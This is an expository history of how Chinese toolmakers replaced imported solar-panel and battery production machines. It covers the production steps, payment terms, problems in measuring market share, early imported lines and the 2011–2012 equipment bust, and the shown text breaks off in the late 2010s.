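# How China came to make its own machines for solar and battery factories

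## The machines in a solar or battery factory and how their origin is measured

Capital goods are the machines, tools and buildings that companies use to make other products. Factories use specialised machines to make solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, and in the 2000s Chinese manufacturers bought most of these machines from Germany, the United States, Switzerland, Japan and Korea. Chinese toolmakers, which build these machines, have since replaced most of the imports and now sell complete production lines abroad.

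A country that makes its own capital goods could expand an industry faster because it does not have to wait for foreign suppliers to increase their capacity. Its machine makers are also close to the factories that use their machines, so they can carry improvements from one order to the next sooner.

A buyer of machines also acquires some of the know-how that went into them. According to *Photovoltaics* (2017), a study from the World Intellectual Property Organization, production equipment played a crucial role in the spread of solar technology, and the early leaders in supplying this equipment were countries with strong semiconductor industries. Solar and chip machines are still closely related, which complicates the trade statistics.

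### Solar machines, from crystal to panel

Most solar panels contain wafers of crystalline silicon. One plant grows the silicon crystals and slices them into wafers, another turns the wafers into cells, and a third joins the cells into panels, which the industry calls modules. The three plants may share a site or be in different countries. A plant's annual capacity is the amount it can make in a year, measured in gigawatts (GW) of peak electrical output.

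A crystal puller melts purified silicon in a quartz crucible, dips in a seed crystal and draws it slowly upward, so that the melt freezes onto it as one long cylinder, called an ingot. Temperature and pulling speed have to stay steady for days, because a small disturbance can ruin the crystal's ordered structure. A wire saw then cuts the ingot into many wafers at once with a web of diamond-coated wire. Each wafer is only about 0.15 millimetres thick, so the saw must keep the whole web at an even tension, or the wafers will vary in thickness and break.

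The first machine in a cell plant is a wet bench, a row of chemical baths that remove saw damage from the wafers and etch their surfaces into microscopic pyramids, which reflect less light. *Abnormal Staebler-Wronski effect of amorphous silicon* (2021), a laboratory study, gives a typical recipe: two minutes in a strong alkaline solution at 80 °C, eight minutes in a weaker one, then cleaning and a dip in hydrofluoric acid. The main difficulty on a production line is keeping the baths constant while thousands of fragile wafers pass through every hour.

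The wafers next go into a diffusion furnace, which heats them in a gas containing phosphorus or boron until some of those atoms enter the surface and form the junction that separates electric charges. Every wafer in a load of hundreds or more must receive nearly the same dose. The choice of atom depends on the cell design. PERC cells, which dominated production until about 2023, have phosphorus at the front and a passivating film at the rear that reduces the loss of charges. TOPCon cells, dominant since 2024, have boron at the front and a thin oxide and a doped silicon layer at the rear. The *Roadmap on Photovoltaic Absorber Materials for Sustainable Energy Conversion* (2023) put the efficiency of mass-produced cells at 23.5% for PERC and about 24.5% for TOPCon.

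Plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition (PECVD) uses a plasma to grow thin films on the wafer from a gas. It is especially important for heterojunction (HJT) cells, which are made by coating a crystalline wafer with amorphous silicon at low temperature. The four amorphous silicon layers in the 2021 laboratory study were between 4 and 15 nanometres thick and were grown at about 200 °C. A production machine has to deposit films a few dozen atoms thick consistently across a whole tray of wafers, which requires even gas flow, even electrical power and a clean vacuum.

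A laser cuts fine openings in the rear film of a PERC cell so that metal can touch the silicon. It must work fast without damaging the silicon. Lasers can also improve the contacts, which *Laser-Enhanced Contact Optimization in Silicon Photovoltaics* (2026) discusses. A screen printer presses silver paste through a patterned mesh to form the lines that collect current. These lines are thinner than a hair, and the printer must place them accurately on every wafer. After printing and heating, a tester measures each cell.

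All of this is harder to do at high speed. TaiyangNews' *Technology Transitions In Solar Cell Production Equipment*, a 2025 survey by a solar trade publication, reports that some tools can each support more than 1 GW of cell production a year. If each cell delivers about 8 watts, a tool must process about 14,000 cells an hour, day and night, to reach 1 GW a year.

In the module plant, a stringer solders cells into strings with thin metal ribbons or wires. The hard part is heating and gripping the cells without cracking them. A laminator then bonds the strings between a glass front and a protective back by heating the stack under vacuum. Its heating plate is larger than a door and must be equally hot everywhere, or bubbles and weak spots remain in the module.

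### Battery machines, from powder to cell

A lithium-ion cell contains two electrodes, the cathode and the anode, each a metal foil with an active coating. A porous separator keeps them apart, and a liquid electrolyte carries lithium ions between them. Manufacturers state a battery plant's annual capacity in gigawatt-hours (GWh), the total energy that a year's output of cells can store. Makers of battery machines need less expertise in vacuum physics than makers of solar machines, but more in controlling long sheets of moving foil.

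The line starts with a mixer, which blends active powder, carbon, binder and solvent into a slurry. Clumps and air bubbles left in the slurry cause defects later. *Cost modeling for the GWh-scale production of modern lithium-ion battery cells* assumes mixers with working volumes of 1,610 litres for anodes and 1,890 litres for cathodes. A coater then spreads the slurry onto foil through a narrow slot and dries it. *Advanced lithium-ion battery process manufacturing equipment for gigafactories* (Nekahi, Feyzi and colleagues, 2025) describes drying ovens up to 70 metres long. The cost model assumes a coating speed of 80 metres a minute, while *Advancing Battery Manufacturing* reports that advanced lines now exceed 100 metres a minute, a speed at which the wet film can break up.

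A roll press, or calender, squeezes the dry coating between two heavy rollers to make it denser. The gap between the rollers must be even across their full width, since too much pressure crushes the particles and too little leaves the electrode thick and poorly conducting. The slitter then cuts the wide foil into strips. Nekahi and colleagues give a target tolerance of 0.1 millimetres and describe efforts to keep burrs on the cut edge below 10 micrometres, because dust from slitting can cause a short circuit inside the cell.

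Factories assemble battery cells by winding or stacking. A winder rolls long strips of cathode, separator and anode into a coil, and must keep the tension constant and the layers aligned to about 0.3 millimetres. A stacker piles up cut sheets of cathode and anode with separator between them. The sheets are flexible and easily damaged, and a fast machine places one about every tenth of a second. Cylindrical cells require winding, very long flat "blade" cells require stacking, and manufacturers of other formats can use either.

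A filling machine injects a measured dose of electrolyte in a very dry room. The liquid has to soak into every pore, so the machine alternates vacuum and pressure, but soaking still typically takes 12 to 24 hours. Formation equipment gives each cell its first slow charges and discharges, during which a protective film grows on the anode. Grading equipment measures capacity and sorts the cells. Both must control the current precisely in thousands of cells at once. Nekahi and colleagues estimate that soaking and formation take three to seven days, that storage for ageing can add two weeks, and that these steps together occupy up to a quarter of the production floor.

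### From order to acceptance

Toolmakers build most battery machines to order, and solar machines also need to be adjusted to the customer's process. The manufacturer and the toolmaker agree on a specification, sign a contract and settle a deposit, often 30% of the price. Some buyers instead order a turnkey line, which is a complete production line from one supplier that comes with installation, a process recipe and training.

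The toolmaker then designs the machine, buys parts and assembles it, which commonly takes three to six months for a battery machine. It runs the machine in front of the customer, collects a second payment, often another 30%, and ships it. At the plant, its engineers install the machine and adjust it on real material until it meets the targets in the contract. The customer signs off the machine only after it meets them. This step, called acceptance, usually triggers a third payment of 30%, and the toolmaker normally books the sale at that point. The customer holds back the last 10% until the warranty ends, often a year later.

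Solar machines follow much the same schedule. *新一轮产业变革浪潮起，激流勇进创佳绩* (崔, 邹 and 王, 2020), a broker's report on the Shenzhen solar toolmaker S.C New Energy, describes the same 30-30-30-10 pattern and puts the time to revenue at about a year and a half. It also uses the pattern to estimate the company's order book. At the end of 2019 the company held 2.2 billion yuan in advance payments. If customers had so far paid 30%, the orders they covered were worth 7.3 billion yuan (2.2 ÷ 0.3); if they had paid 60%, the orders were worth 3.7 billion (2.2 ÷ 0.6). Revenue in 2019 was 2.5 billion, so between one and a half and three years' worth of sales, at the 2019 rate, had yet to appear in revenue.

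The lag is most misleading when a building boom starts or stops. S.C New Energy (捷佳伟创) had revenue of 6.0 billion yuan in 2022, 8.7 billion in 2023 and 18.9 billion in 2024, according to its annual financial report, *2024 年度财务决算报告* (2025). Its cash flow from operations fell by 16% in 2024 although revenue more than doubled, which fits a business whose customers pay much of the price before the sale appears in the accounts. Revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was still 59% higher than a year earlier, according to its *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025). Yet TaiyangNews wrote in the same year that TOPCon had become representative of overcapacity.

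Battery toolmakers' shipments and revenue also diverge. One Shenzhen maker of stacking machines shipped 596 machines of all kinds in 2023 and 236 in 2024, a fall of 60%, while its revenue fell by 1%. Price differences between models account for some of this, but many of the machines that customers accepted in 2024 had probably shipped the year before. A Chinese market share calculated from toolmakers' revenue therefore reflects purchasing decisions made one or two years earlier, and understates the current share while it is rising.

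### What counts as a Chinese machine

Domestic share is the percentage of newly bought machines, by value, that comes from Chinese-owned toolmakers. Counting machines or suppliers instead can give a very different figure. Suppose a factory buys eight machines at 5 million yuan each from three Chinese companies, and two machines at 40 million yuan each from two foreign ones. The domestic share is 80% by number of machines and 60% by number of suppliers, but only 33% by value, because the Chinese machines cost 40 million yuan out of a total of 120 million. Where local toolmakers start with the simpler and cheaper machines, their share by number of machines will be much higher than their share by value.

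Published figures can confuse the number of suppliers with their percentage share. Nekahi and colleagues, drawing on a consultancy's 2022 article, give China 14% of the world's key coating equipment suppliers and 17% of those for cell assembly. But the figures for all regions add up to only 33 for coating and 52 for assembly, so they are probably counts of suppliers mislabeled as percentages. If so, China had 14 of the 33 coating suppliers, or 42%, though this doesn't show how much each of them sold.

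A machine can also be made in one country by a company owned in another. If a Japanese-owned company assembles a machine in Suzhou for a Chinese customer, the machine does not appear in China's import statistics, but it does not belong in the domestic share either. Some toolmakers have no single nationality. ESIA (2024), from the European Solar PV Industry Alliance, lists the home of Linton, a supplier of crystal-growing equipment, as "USA/China". The importer may not know a machine's origin in advance. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a crystal grower and a wire saw* (2009) replaced a ruling issued three weeks earlier for a Sanyo solar plant in Oregon. The earlier ruling had named Japan and Switzerland as the countries of origin, and the importer's lawyers then wrote that the place of production was still unknown.

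A Chinese machine may contain foreign core components, the bought-in parts that determine its performance. If a toolmaker spends 3 million yuan on imported vacuum pumps and power supplies and sells the finished machine for 10 million, the usual calculation counts all 10 million as domestic.

Customs records give the value of machines that cross a border, but solar equipment is hard to isolate in them because it shares heading 8486 of the international product code with other machines. In the World Customs Organization's *Système harmonisé*, this heading covers machines for making semiconductor wafers, semiconductor devices, integrated circuits and flat panel displays, along with their parts. Solar cells are semiconductor devices, and a note in the American tariff, published by the U.S. International Trade Commission, expressly includes photosensitive devices under the heading.

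The finer subdivisions of heading 8486 do not separate solar machines from chip machines. U.S. Customs and Border Protection placed a laminator for solar panels under 8486.20 in *The tariff classification of a NPC Laminator from Japan* (2016), and gave the same code to a machine for drawing microscopic patterns on semiconductors in *The tariff classification of an Electron Beam Lithography System from Germany* (2025). A rise in China's imports of chip machines can therefore hide a fall in its imports of solar machines. Battery machines fall outside heading 8486 and are spread across several headings for general machinery, where they are just as hard to isolate.

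Toolmakers' own disclosures fill only some of the gaps. TaiyangNews found suppliers wary of publishing detailed specifications of their tools for back-contact cells, a newer design with all its metal contacts on the rear. Many of the available market figures come from consultancies, often hired by toolmakers that want to list their shares. Companies applying to list in Hong Kong commonly hire a consultancy to estimate the size of their market and their rank in it. One battery toolmaker agreed to pay 400,000 yuan for this work. These companies have an interest in a market definition that ranks them near the top.

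Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment's market share depends heavily on how the market is defined. The company dates from 2002 and builds machines for both batteries and solar panels (China Daily, 2026). A consultancy's research in its prospectus gave it 15.5% of the world market for lithium-ion battery equipment in 2024, according to The Bamboo Works' *Top battery equipment supplier gets regulatory nod hoping to follow CATL's success*. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, was an important early customer. A company profile on the Hong Kong financial site etnet gives a share of 2.9% for the same year, in a wider market of "new energy intelligent equipment". Both numbers can be right because they cover different markets. Auditors check a listed company's revenue, but the consultancy has to estimate everyone else's and decide which companies belong in the market, so the share is less reliable than the revenue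 behind it. The 15.5% is also a share of world sales, including machines for factories abroad, so it does not directly measure how much Chinese factories still import.

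## Imported solar lines and the first Chinese machines, to 2011

China's solar industry used imported machines from the start. Between 1979 and 1992, eight state-owned companies and research institutes bought turnkey lines and separate machines from American and Canadian suppliers, according to *How China became a leader in solar PV* (Huang, Negro and colleagues, 2016), a history based on 1,348 Chinese journal articles and eight interviews. *Innovation and Technology Transfer Across Global Value Chains* (Gallagher and Zhang, 2013), a Tufts University case study, dates the first imported lines to 1985 and puts the country's annual capacity at 4.5 megawatts (MW), where it stayed until 2002.

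UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, planned on the same small scale. It drew up a project for a Chinese wafer plant that would supply 1 MW of cells a year, with a pilot cell line of 0.5 MW. One expert whom Huang and colleagues interviewed thought the early imports had done almost nothing for China's ability to make solar technology, but had trained people who later became senior technical staff at new solar companies.

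Those companies appeared around 2000, and European subsidies gave them a market. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and revised it in 2004. Chinese companies with no experience in solar then bought turnkey cell lines to meet the demand. According to Huang and colleagues, they typically earned back the price of a line in less than a year.

The solar researcher Shi Zhengrong founded Suntech in Wuxi in 2001. The company finished a 10 MW line in September 2002, a 15 MW line in 2003 and a 25 MW line in 2004. Its output grew from about 1 MW in 2002 to 364 MW in 2007, according to Marukawa's University of Tokyo study, *太陽電池産業の現状と尚徳電力（サンテック）の日本進出*. Yingli, in Hebei province, bought a complete set of foreign machines for making wafers, cells and modules. LDK Solar, whose founder had previously manufactured gloves and other protective equipment, started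 with wafers. Solarplaza's *Enormous growth of Chinese PV industry*, a trade report from about 2006, describes LDK's plan to spend €58 million on a 75 MW plant with machines from the American company GT Equipment Technologies.

### What came with the machines

*Innovation and international technology transfer* (2010), by the Paris economists de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, is the most detailed study of these purchases written at the time. They analysed 79,642 solar patents published before 2010 and interviewed people in the Chinese industry. Their abstract mentions ten Chinese companies, but their appendix lists nine and a university solar institute. The companies ranged from Suntech, with 8,000 employees, to a module maker with 120.

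The economists concluded that China had acquired solar manufacturing technology mainly by buying machines and recruiting people trained abroad. Foreign investment mattered less, since only three of the nine largest manufacturers had foreign investment links, and those three started later than the Chinese pioneers. Licensing hardly mattered, and they knew of only one case, in which the German company Johanna Solar licensed its technology to a firm in Shandong in 2008.

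A machine purchase usually included training for the engineers and technicians who would run the line. Large manufacturers also formed partnerships with their equipment suppliers and told them about production problems and the solutions they had found. Some of these agreements gave the manufacturer exclusive use of an improvement for a time. After that, the supplier could build it into machines for other customers, so a new entrant could gain some of what its competitors had learned by buying those machines.

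Marukawa describes the same process from the Japanese side. When toolmakers such as Applied Materials of the United States and Ulvac of Japan began to sell turnkey lines, the experience that Sharp, Kyocera and other Japanese cell makers had built up over decades became less valuable. But Marukawa thinks these companies fell behind mainly because they had failed to secure enough purified silicon during a worldwide shortage, and Sharp's largest cell plant ran at about half its capacity in 2007.

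Imported lines brought Chinese cells close to the best foreign ones in efficiency. Marukawa reports that Suntech's mass-produced monocrystalline cells were 17.5% efficient and Sanyo's 19.7%. But Nahm (2023) writes in *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?* that by 2007 Chinese companies were mass-producing modules with cells at least as efficient as their competitors'. Both accounts can be correct if most competitors were well behind Sanyo.

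The companies that built the machines also spent a much larger share of their revenue on research than the cell makers did. WIPO reports that the German toolmaker Centrotherm spent 6.8% of its revenue on research and development in 2010, while four large Chinese cell makers spent between 0.4% and 2.5%. Cell makers that bought Centrotherm's machines paid for some of that research through the purchase price.

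The rest of the know-how came with people who had studied or worked abroad. Shi had taken his doctorate at the University of New South Wales and worked for an Australian solar company before he returned to China. He told Gallagher and Zhang that "buying is a great strategy for acquiring technology." De la Tour and colleagues found that 61% of board members at the three largest Chinese manufacturers had studied or worked abroad. People with this experience knew which machines to look for.

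Engineers also moved between Chinese companies. Three of the companies that de la Tour and colleagues interviewed complained that employees had left for competitors or to start their own firms, and the nine largest manufacturers had agreed not to hire each other's skilled staff. Huang and colleagues report that new Chinese PhDs in solar cell technology could earn about 500,000 yuan (roughly $61,000) a year.

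The patent data are less informative about machines than their volume suggests. Chinese inventors accounted for about 15% of the world's patented cell and module inventions in 2006–2007, well below China's 27% share of production in 2007. Applicants extended only 1% of Chinese patents to other countries, compared with 26% of Japanese ones. Interviewees said companies patented minor inventions to impress the officials who awarded subsidies, and kept important process improvements secret. Patents therefore omit much of what engineers learned by running a line, and the study relies mainly on interviews to explain how know-how was transferred through machines.

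### Who sold the machines

To see how open the market was, de la Tour and colleagues counted the equipment suppliers listed in ENF, an online directory of solar companies, in November 2009.

| Stage | Equipment suppliers | Suppliers offering turnkey lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ingots | 70 | 1 |
| Wafers | 178 | 9 |
| Cells | 335 | 15 |
| Modules | 234 | 26 |

They used these counts to explain why Chinese companies had entered cells and modules first. A newcomer to cell making could choose among 15 sellers of complete lines, use the competition between them to bargain for a lower price, and start production with little technical knowledge, while a newcomer to ingots had only one seller. Purifying silicon was harder still, because the cost depended on precise control of chemical reactions and the established producers kept their methods secret. China's market shares in 2007 fit this explanation: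 27% in cells and modules, under 5% in ingots and wafers, and 2.5% in silicon. The cost of a plant does not explain the pattern, since a cell plant cost more than a wafer plant of the same capacity.

Causation could also run partly the other way, because toolmakers enter markets where they expect many customers. And LDK built a wafer business around machines from one foreign supplier. Silicon is the more convincing case. Huang and colleagues describe how ORISI Silicon, a Chinese company, bought a pilot line from Russia and began production before the technology was ready.

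By 2009 China had many toolmakers, but most sold individual machines and almost none could supply a turnkey line. De la Tour and colleagues counted companies because few toolmakers published their sales, and they called the count a rough indicator. The count includes Applied Materials as a single supplier, although its solar equipment revenue exceeded $1 billion in 2009, according to VLSI Research's *应用材料蝉联2009年光伏设备供应商排名榜首* (2010). That was at least 13% of the $7.7 billion market that year.

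WIPO's list of the ten largest solar equipment companies in 2011 has one Chinese name.

| Company | Headquarters | Industry of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Semiconductors |
| Centrotherm | Germany | Semiconductors and electronics |
| Meyer Burger | Switzerland | Semiconductors and electronics |
| GTAT | United States | Electronics |
| Schmid | Germany | Electronics |
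| Komatsu-NTC | Japan | Semiconductors |
| Oerlikon | Switzerland | Semiconductors |
| Apollo | United States | Electronics |
| RENA | Germany | Electronics |
| JGST | China | Solar |

The nine foreign companies had all come from semiconductors or electronics and adapted skills from those industries to solar production. Gallagher and Zhang put JGST's share of the world market below 2% in 2012 and place it only among the top 100 equipment suppliers. JGST could still have ranked tenth with that share if the companies below the leaders each sold little, but either way China's many toolmakers had a small part of the market by value.

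### Mixing local and imported machines

Because Chinese toolmakers sold mostly single machines, only a manufacturer able to design its own line could benefit from their lower prices. Its engineers had to match the speed of each machine to the next, adjust the process when they replaced one model with another, and find the fault when a batch of cells came out badly. A company that bought a turnkey line could leave much of this work to the supplier. The returning scientists and the engineers trained on earlier lines therefore became more valuable to a company once cheap local machines were available.

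One leading manufacturer bought 80% of its cell-making equipment abroad, mostly from Germany and the United States, according to Gallagher and Zhang. They do not describe the other 20%, but presumably at least some of it was Chinese.

Chinese machines might have won a larger share, given how much cheaper they were, but one of Huang and colleagues' interviewees said that manufacturers in 2004–2008 preferred German machines because they were more stable and reliable, while Chinese machines needed frequent repairs that stopped production. Stoppages were especially expensive while solar was so profitable. Suppose a line costs 100 million yuan and earns that back in a year, or about 2 million yuan a week. If a Chinese machine is 4 million yuan cheaper than a German one but stops the whole line for two extra weeks in its first year, the buyer loses the entire saving. At a tenth of the profit, those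 two weeks would cost only 400,000 yuan, and the Chinese machine would be the better buy. High margins therefore protected foreign toolmakers, at least until orders collapsed in 2011–2012.

De la Tour and colleagues found that some manufacturers saved money by replacing equipment with cheaper workers as they adapted their lines to Chinese conditions. The clearest opportunity was in module assembly, where workers could solder cells together by hand instead of using a stringer. The companies they interviewed put labour at 1–2% of the total cost of module production in China, compared with 5–10% in developed countries. Doubling the workforce would therefore raise a Chinese plant's costs by only 1–2%, so a stringer was worth buying only if it was cheap or soldered noticeably better than workers did.

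Gallagher and Zhang disagree that cheap labour mattered much, because production was highly automated "even in China". The studies may differ partly because they drew on different factories. Gallagher and Zhang's interviews date from 2010 to 2012 and their examples are mostly leading companies, while de la Tour and colleagues also visited small module makers. De la Tour and colleagues' figures for 2008 imply about 8 employees per megawatt of cells at Suntech and about 17 at the much smaller Topsolar. This is consistent with smaller plants using more manual labour, although large plants also need fewer managers and support staff per megawatt.

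Gallagher and Zhang see another advantage in the Chinese workforce, because manufacturers could send workers home when orders fell and rehire them later. A company that had bought a machine on credit would still have to repay the loan, so hand work also reduced the risk of building a plant.

### Where the first Chinese toolmakers came from

Many of the first Chinese solar machines came from organisations that already made chipmaking equipment. In *Domestic Equipment Suppliers in China Seek Both Semiconductor and Solar Industry Growth*, an article from about 2008 for the chip equipment association SEMI, Feng and Tracy counted about 80 Chinese semiconductor equipment companies. Many were research institutes with roots in the military industry and had sold only to universities and other institutes. They were small by foreign standards, and investment in solar factories had become one of the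 main reasons they were growing.

The 48th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned electronics group, is the best-documented example. The institute was founded in 1964 and built chip equipment, including furnaces, etching machines and ion implanters. Diffusion furnaces for chips and for solar cells work on the same principle, but solar furnaces must process far more wafers at a much lower cost. The group set up a subsidiary, Red Solar, in 2009. Its products now include diffusion furnaces, PECVD machines and turnkey lines, according to TaiyangNews' *TOPCon Process Equipment By CETC Red Solar*.

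The institute's market share is unclear. A company description in a trade directory, Abachy's *CETC Solar Energy Holdings Co Ltd*, claims 80% of the Chinese market for cell-making equipment. That figure can't have been its share by value in the 2000s, when most of the equipment came from Europe and the United States. It might refer to a later year or to one type of machine.

Beijing SevenStar HuaChuang Electronics had a similar range. Feng and Tracy list it as a maker of thermal and surface-treatment equipment for chips. A solar cell plant needs closely related equipment, namely diffusion furnaces and wet benches.

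The makers of wafer-production equipment had more varied backgrounds. Feng and Tracy's list includes a crystal-growing research centre at Xi'an University of Technology, Beijing JingYunTong Vacuum Equipment and Lanzhou Rapid Equipment Manufacturing. The last two names suggest that general machinery makers were also involved, but the evidence for this is thinner than for the institutes' involvement. WIPO classifies JGST, the only Chinese company in its top ten, as having started in solar.

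Researchers disagree about what these toolmakers learned from imported machines. De la Tour and colleagues see the appearance of Chinese toolmakers as evidence that the equipment trade had spread the technology. Huang and colleagues credit the toolmakers' own research and development for their competence, because several interviewees said that companies from the chip industry had a good technical background and could adapt quickly.

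Neither study follows a particular machine from an imported model to a Chinese one, which would be the best test. The evidence from the institutes favours Huang and colleagues on the basic engineering, since CETC's 48th Institute could learn to build furnaces without a German solar model. But it needed customers who could specify how evenly and how fast a solar furnace had to work, and by the mid-2000s those customers had learned this on imported lines.

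### Open market or deliberate policy

De la Tour and colleagues attribute the industry's start mainly to an open world market for machines. Manufacturers could buy from competing suppliers, patents did not prevent them from doing so, and customers in Europe wanted the panels. Gallagher and Zhang likewise found that the initial transfer of technology met remarkably few barriers. The timing supports this view. Centrotherm was selling to Chinese customers by 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, but the central government did not introduce a national subsidy for solar demand until 2009. In a later version of their case study, *Innovation and technology transfer through global value chains* (2016), Zhang and Gallagher call the government's incentives "belated".

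Supporters of the policy explanation can point to earlier programmes. The central government funded solar research, and a national plan drafted in 1995 mentioned solar machinery. In 2002 the government began a programme to electrify 783 villages with an expected 12 MW of small hydropower, solar and wind-solar systems. That was a significant order for an industry with 4.5 MW of annual capacity. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, cites a 2007 industry report that listed both government programmes and European demand among the causes of the rise in Chinese output.

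But the home market was soon far too small for Chinese solar manufacturers. China installed only about 5 MW in 2005, according to Solarplaza's *Solar cells and modules made in China will come*, while Suntech alone produced 68 MW. The research money also had little effect on factories, because universities and manufacturers seldom worked together, as Huang and colleagues found.

Nahm concludes that local governments drove the solar industry's early growth and that the central government mostly reacted to what they did. Wuxi invited Shi to set up Suntech, and Nahm reports that the local government put in $6 million for a 75% stake. The city of Xinyu gave LDK money, staff and cheap electricity. Huai'an, in Jiangsu province, refunded half of the real interest on loans for factory equipment, along with part of a company's electricity bill and taxes. Without this local support, there would probably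 have been fewer and smaller Chinese buyers in the world market for machines.

However, this support went to companies that used machines, and the Huai'an refund could help pay for a German furnace as well as a Chinese one. Jiangsu's solar research plans in 2006 focused on cell efficiency, thin films and systems that concentrate sunlight, rather than on production machines. The state had helped toolmakers much earlier by building up electronics institutes, but for military and chip work, not solar.

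A deliberate effort to replace foreign solar machines began only at the end of the period. In 2010 the central government named solar technology and advanced manufacturing equipment among its strategic industries. Its five-year plan for solar, published in 2012, set a target of making 80% of the industry's production equipment in China by 2015.

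## Replacement of imported wafer and cell machines, 2011 to 2020

China adopted its target of making 80% of its solar production equipment at home just as the world market for that equipment collapsed. Manufacturers spent $12.9 billion on solar production machines in 2011 and only $3.6 billion in 2012, according to *Solar PV Equipment Spending Declines 72% to $3.6 Billion in 2012* (2013), a press release from the market research company NPD Solarbuzz. When spending recovered, Chinese toolmakers won many of the orders that would once have gone to toolmakers in Europe, the United States or Japan.

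### The equipment bust of 2011–2012

Solar manufacturers bought far more machines in 2010 and 2011 than they needed. The resulting glut of panels pushed prices down, and most manufacturers stopped expanding. In the first nine months of 2012, manufacturers cancelled or postponed more than $3 billion of machine orders, according to Solar Industry's *An Industry Turning Point?* (2012). Toolmakers' order backlogs shrank by about 30% in each of four consecutive quarters, to roughly a quarter of their original size (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

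A toolmaker's book-to-bill ratio is its new orders divided by its sales, and a ratio below 1 means that its order book is shrinking. In the third quarter of 2012 the industry's ratio fell below zero, because customers cancelled more orders than they placed. The analyst Ray Lian, in pv magazine's *PV book-to-bill ratio in the red* (2012), saw some good in this, because manufacturers had now dropped most of their old expansion plans and the glut could start to clear. The glut cleared slowly. In October 2012 NPD Solarbuzz forecast that manufacturers would spend about $5 billion on machines in 2013, but by January 2013 it had cut the forecast to $2.2 billion. The ratio was still only 0.88 in early 2015, according to Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology news service.

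Crystal-growing furnaces were especially oversupplied. Digitimes reported that supply exceeded demand by 100%, that cheap second-hand machines were available, and that about ten Chinese solar companies hoped to sell equipment. These used machines competed with new Chinese furnaces as well as foreign ones. Chinese toolmakers also had trouble collecting money from customers. An arbitration commission ruled that the wafer maker LDK owed the Chinese furnace maker JYT 293 million yuan ($46 million).

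LDK's American supplier, by then called GT Advanced Technologies, lost almost its entire market for solar furnaces within a year. Its main solar product was a furnace that casts silicon into large blocks containing many crystals. GT's quarterly revenue from solar equipment fell from $111.2 million to $34.4 million at the end of 2011, according to Semiconductor Today's *GT’s sapphire furnaces counteract dip in polysilicon equipment revenue* (2012). By the third quarter of 2012 it was $1.6 million, according to EnergyTrend's *Quarterly Revenue and Non-GAAP EPS Within Guidance Range*. In December GT announced it would leave the casting furnace market, according to PV Tech's *Solar shakeout* (2012).

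Equipment for purifying silicon kept GT going a little longer. The New Hampshire business magazine NHBR reported that this equipment brought in $461 million of the company's $734 million revenue in 2012, while the solar equipment division brought in less than 7%. GT's total revenue fell to $266 million in the first nine months of 2013, from $631 million in the same period of 2012, according to its quarterly *10-Q* filing (GT Advanced Technologies, 2013). GT went bankrupt in 2014 after a contract to make sapphire for Apple failed, so Chinese toolmakers were not the immediate cause.

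Centrotherm, the German maker of furnaces and turnkey lines, applied for insolvency protection in July 2012, according to Semiconductor Today's *centrotherm photovoltaics files for insolvency proceedings under its own administration* (2012). In its announcement, centrotherm photovoltaics (2012) still called itself the world market leader in thermal equipment and promised to concentrate on building machines. It survived, but WIPO puts its operating margin before depreciation at −10.7% in 2015.

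Two years before the bust reached its lowest point, GT, Centrotherm, Meyer Burger and Applied Materials each had at least $1 billion of solar orders on their books. Sales at Meyer Burger, the Swiss maker of wire saws and coating machines, fell from about 1.3 billion Swiss francs in 2011 to about 0.2 billion in 2013. Applied Materials also lost most of its solar sales, but its much larger chip equipment business could absorb the loss. NPD Solarbuzz expected eight toolmakers to earn more than $100 million from solar in 2012, down from 23 the year before.

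The bust also ended the high profits that had made stoppages expensive and German machines worth their price. Hart (2020), in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar Photovoltaics Industry*, cites an estimated median operating margin of −40% in 2011 and −30% in 2012 for a group of large, mostly Chinese solar manufacturers. Cheaper Chinese machines became more attractive, but manufacturers at first had little money to buy any machines, so Chinese toolmakers made most of their gains after the market recovered.

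### The switch, machine by machine

The table gives rough dates for when Chinese toolmakers began to win most new orders from factories in China. The date for screen printers comes from an industry ranking, and the others are estimates.

| Machine | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese challengers | Approximate switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal puller | Kayex (United States) | Jingsheng, Linton | Early to mid-2010s |
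| Diamond-wire saw | Meyer Burger (Switzerland), Komatsu-NTC (Japan) | Gaoce, Linton | 2016–2018 |
| Diffusion furnace | Centrotherm (Germany), Tempress (Netherlands) | S.C New Energy, CETC's 48th Institute | Mid-2010s |
| PECVD machine | Centrotherm, Meyer Burger | S.C New Energy, CETC's 48th Institute | Mid-2010s; later for PERC rear films |
| PERC laser | InnoLas and Rofin (Germany) | DR Laser | 2016–2018 |
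| Stringer | teamtechnik (Germany), Meyer Burger | Autowell, Lead Intelligent | Mid-2010s |
| Screen printer | Baccini (Italy, owned by Applied Materials) | Maxwell | 2016 |

In June 2016, a government plan listed the main solar machines that China still needed a concentrated effort to develop: continuous crystal pullers, saws for multicrystalline silicon, high-capacity low-pressure diffusion furnaces, machines for passivating the rear of a cell, and two-lane screen printers that print each line twice. Chinese companies already made simpler versions of most of these machines. Suzhou Maxwell Technologies' share prospectus (2018), which reproduces the list, describes China as basically able to supply the full set of solar machines by 2018. Maxwell was selling shares and may have overstated China's progress, but the list suggests that Chinese machines replaced imports of the more advanced types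 mainly after 2016.

Demand for crystal pullers grew as the solar industry switched from multicrystalline to monocrystalline wafers. Multicrystalline silicon, which GT's furnaces cast, still had 80% of the market in 2016. China's solar industry association expected that share to fall to 48% by 2025, but monocrystalline wafers already had about 90% of the market by 2020. Manufacturers needed pullers instead of casting furnaces, and Chinese companies were already good at making pullers. Jingsheng, in Zhejiang province, built pullers that could control crystal growth automatically for days. Later models held more silicon and could be refilled while the crucible was still hot, so one crucible yielded several ingots. Linton, of Dalian, bought its American competitor Kayex in 2013.

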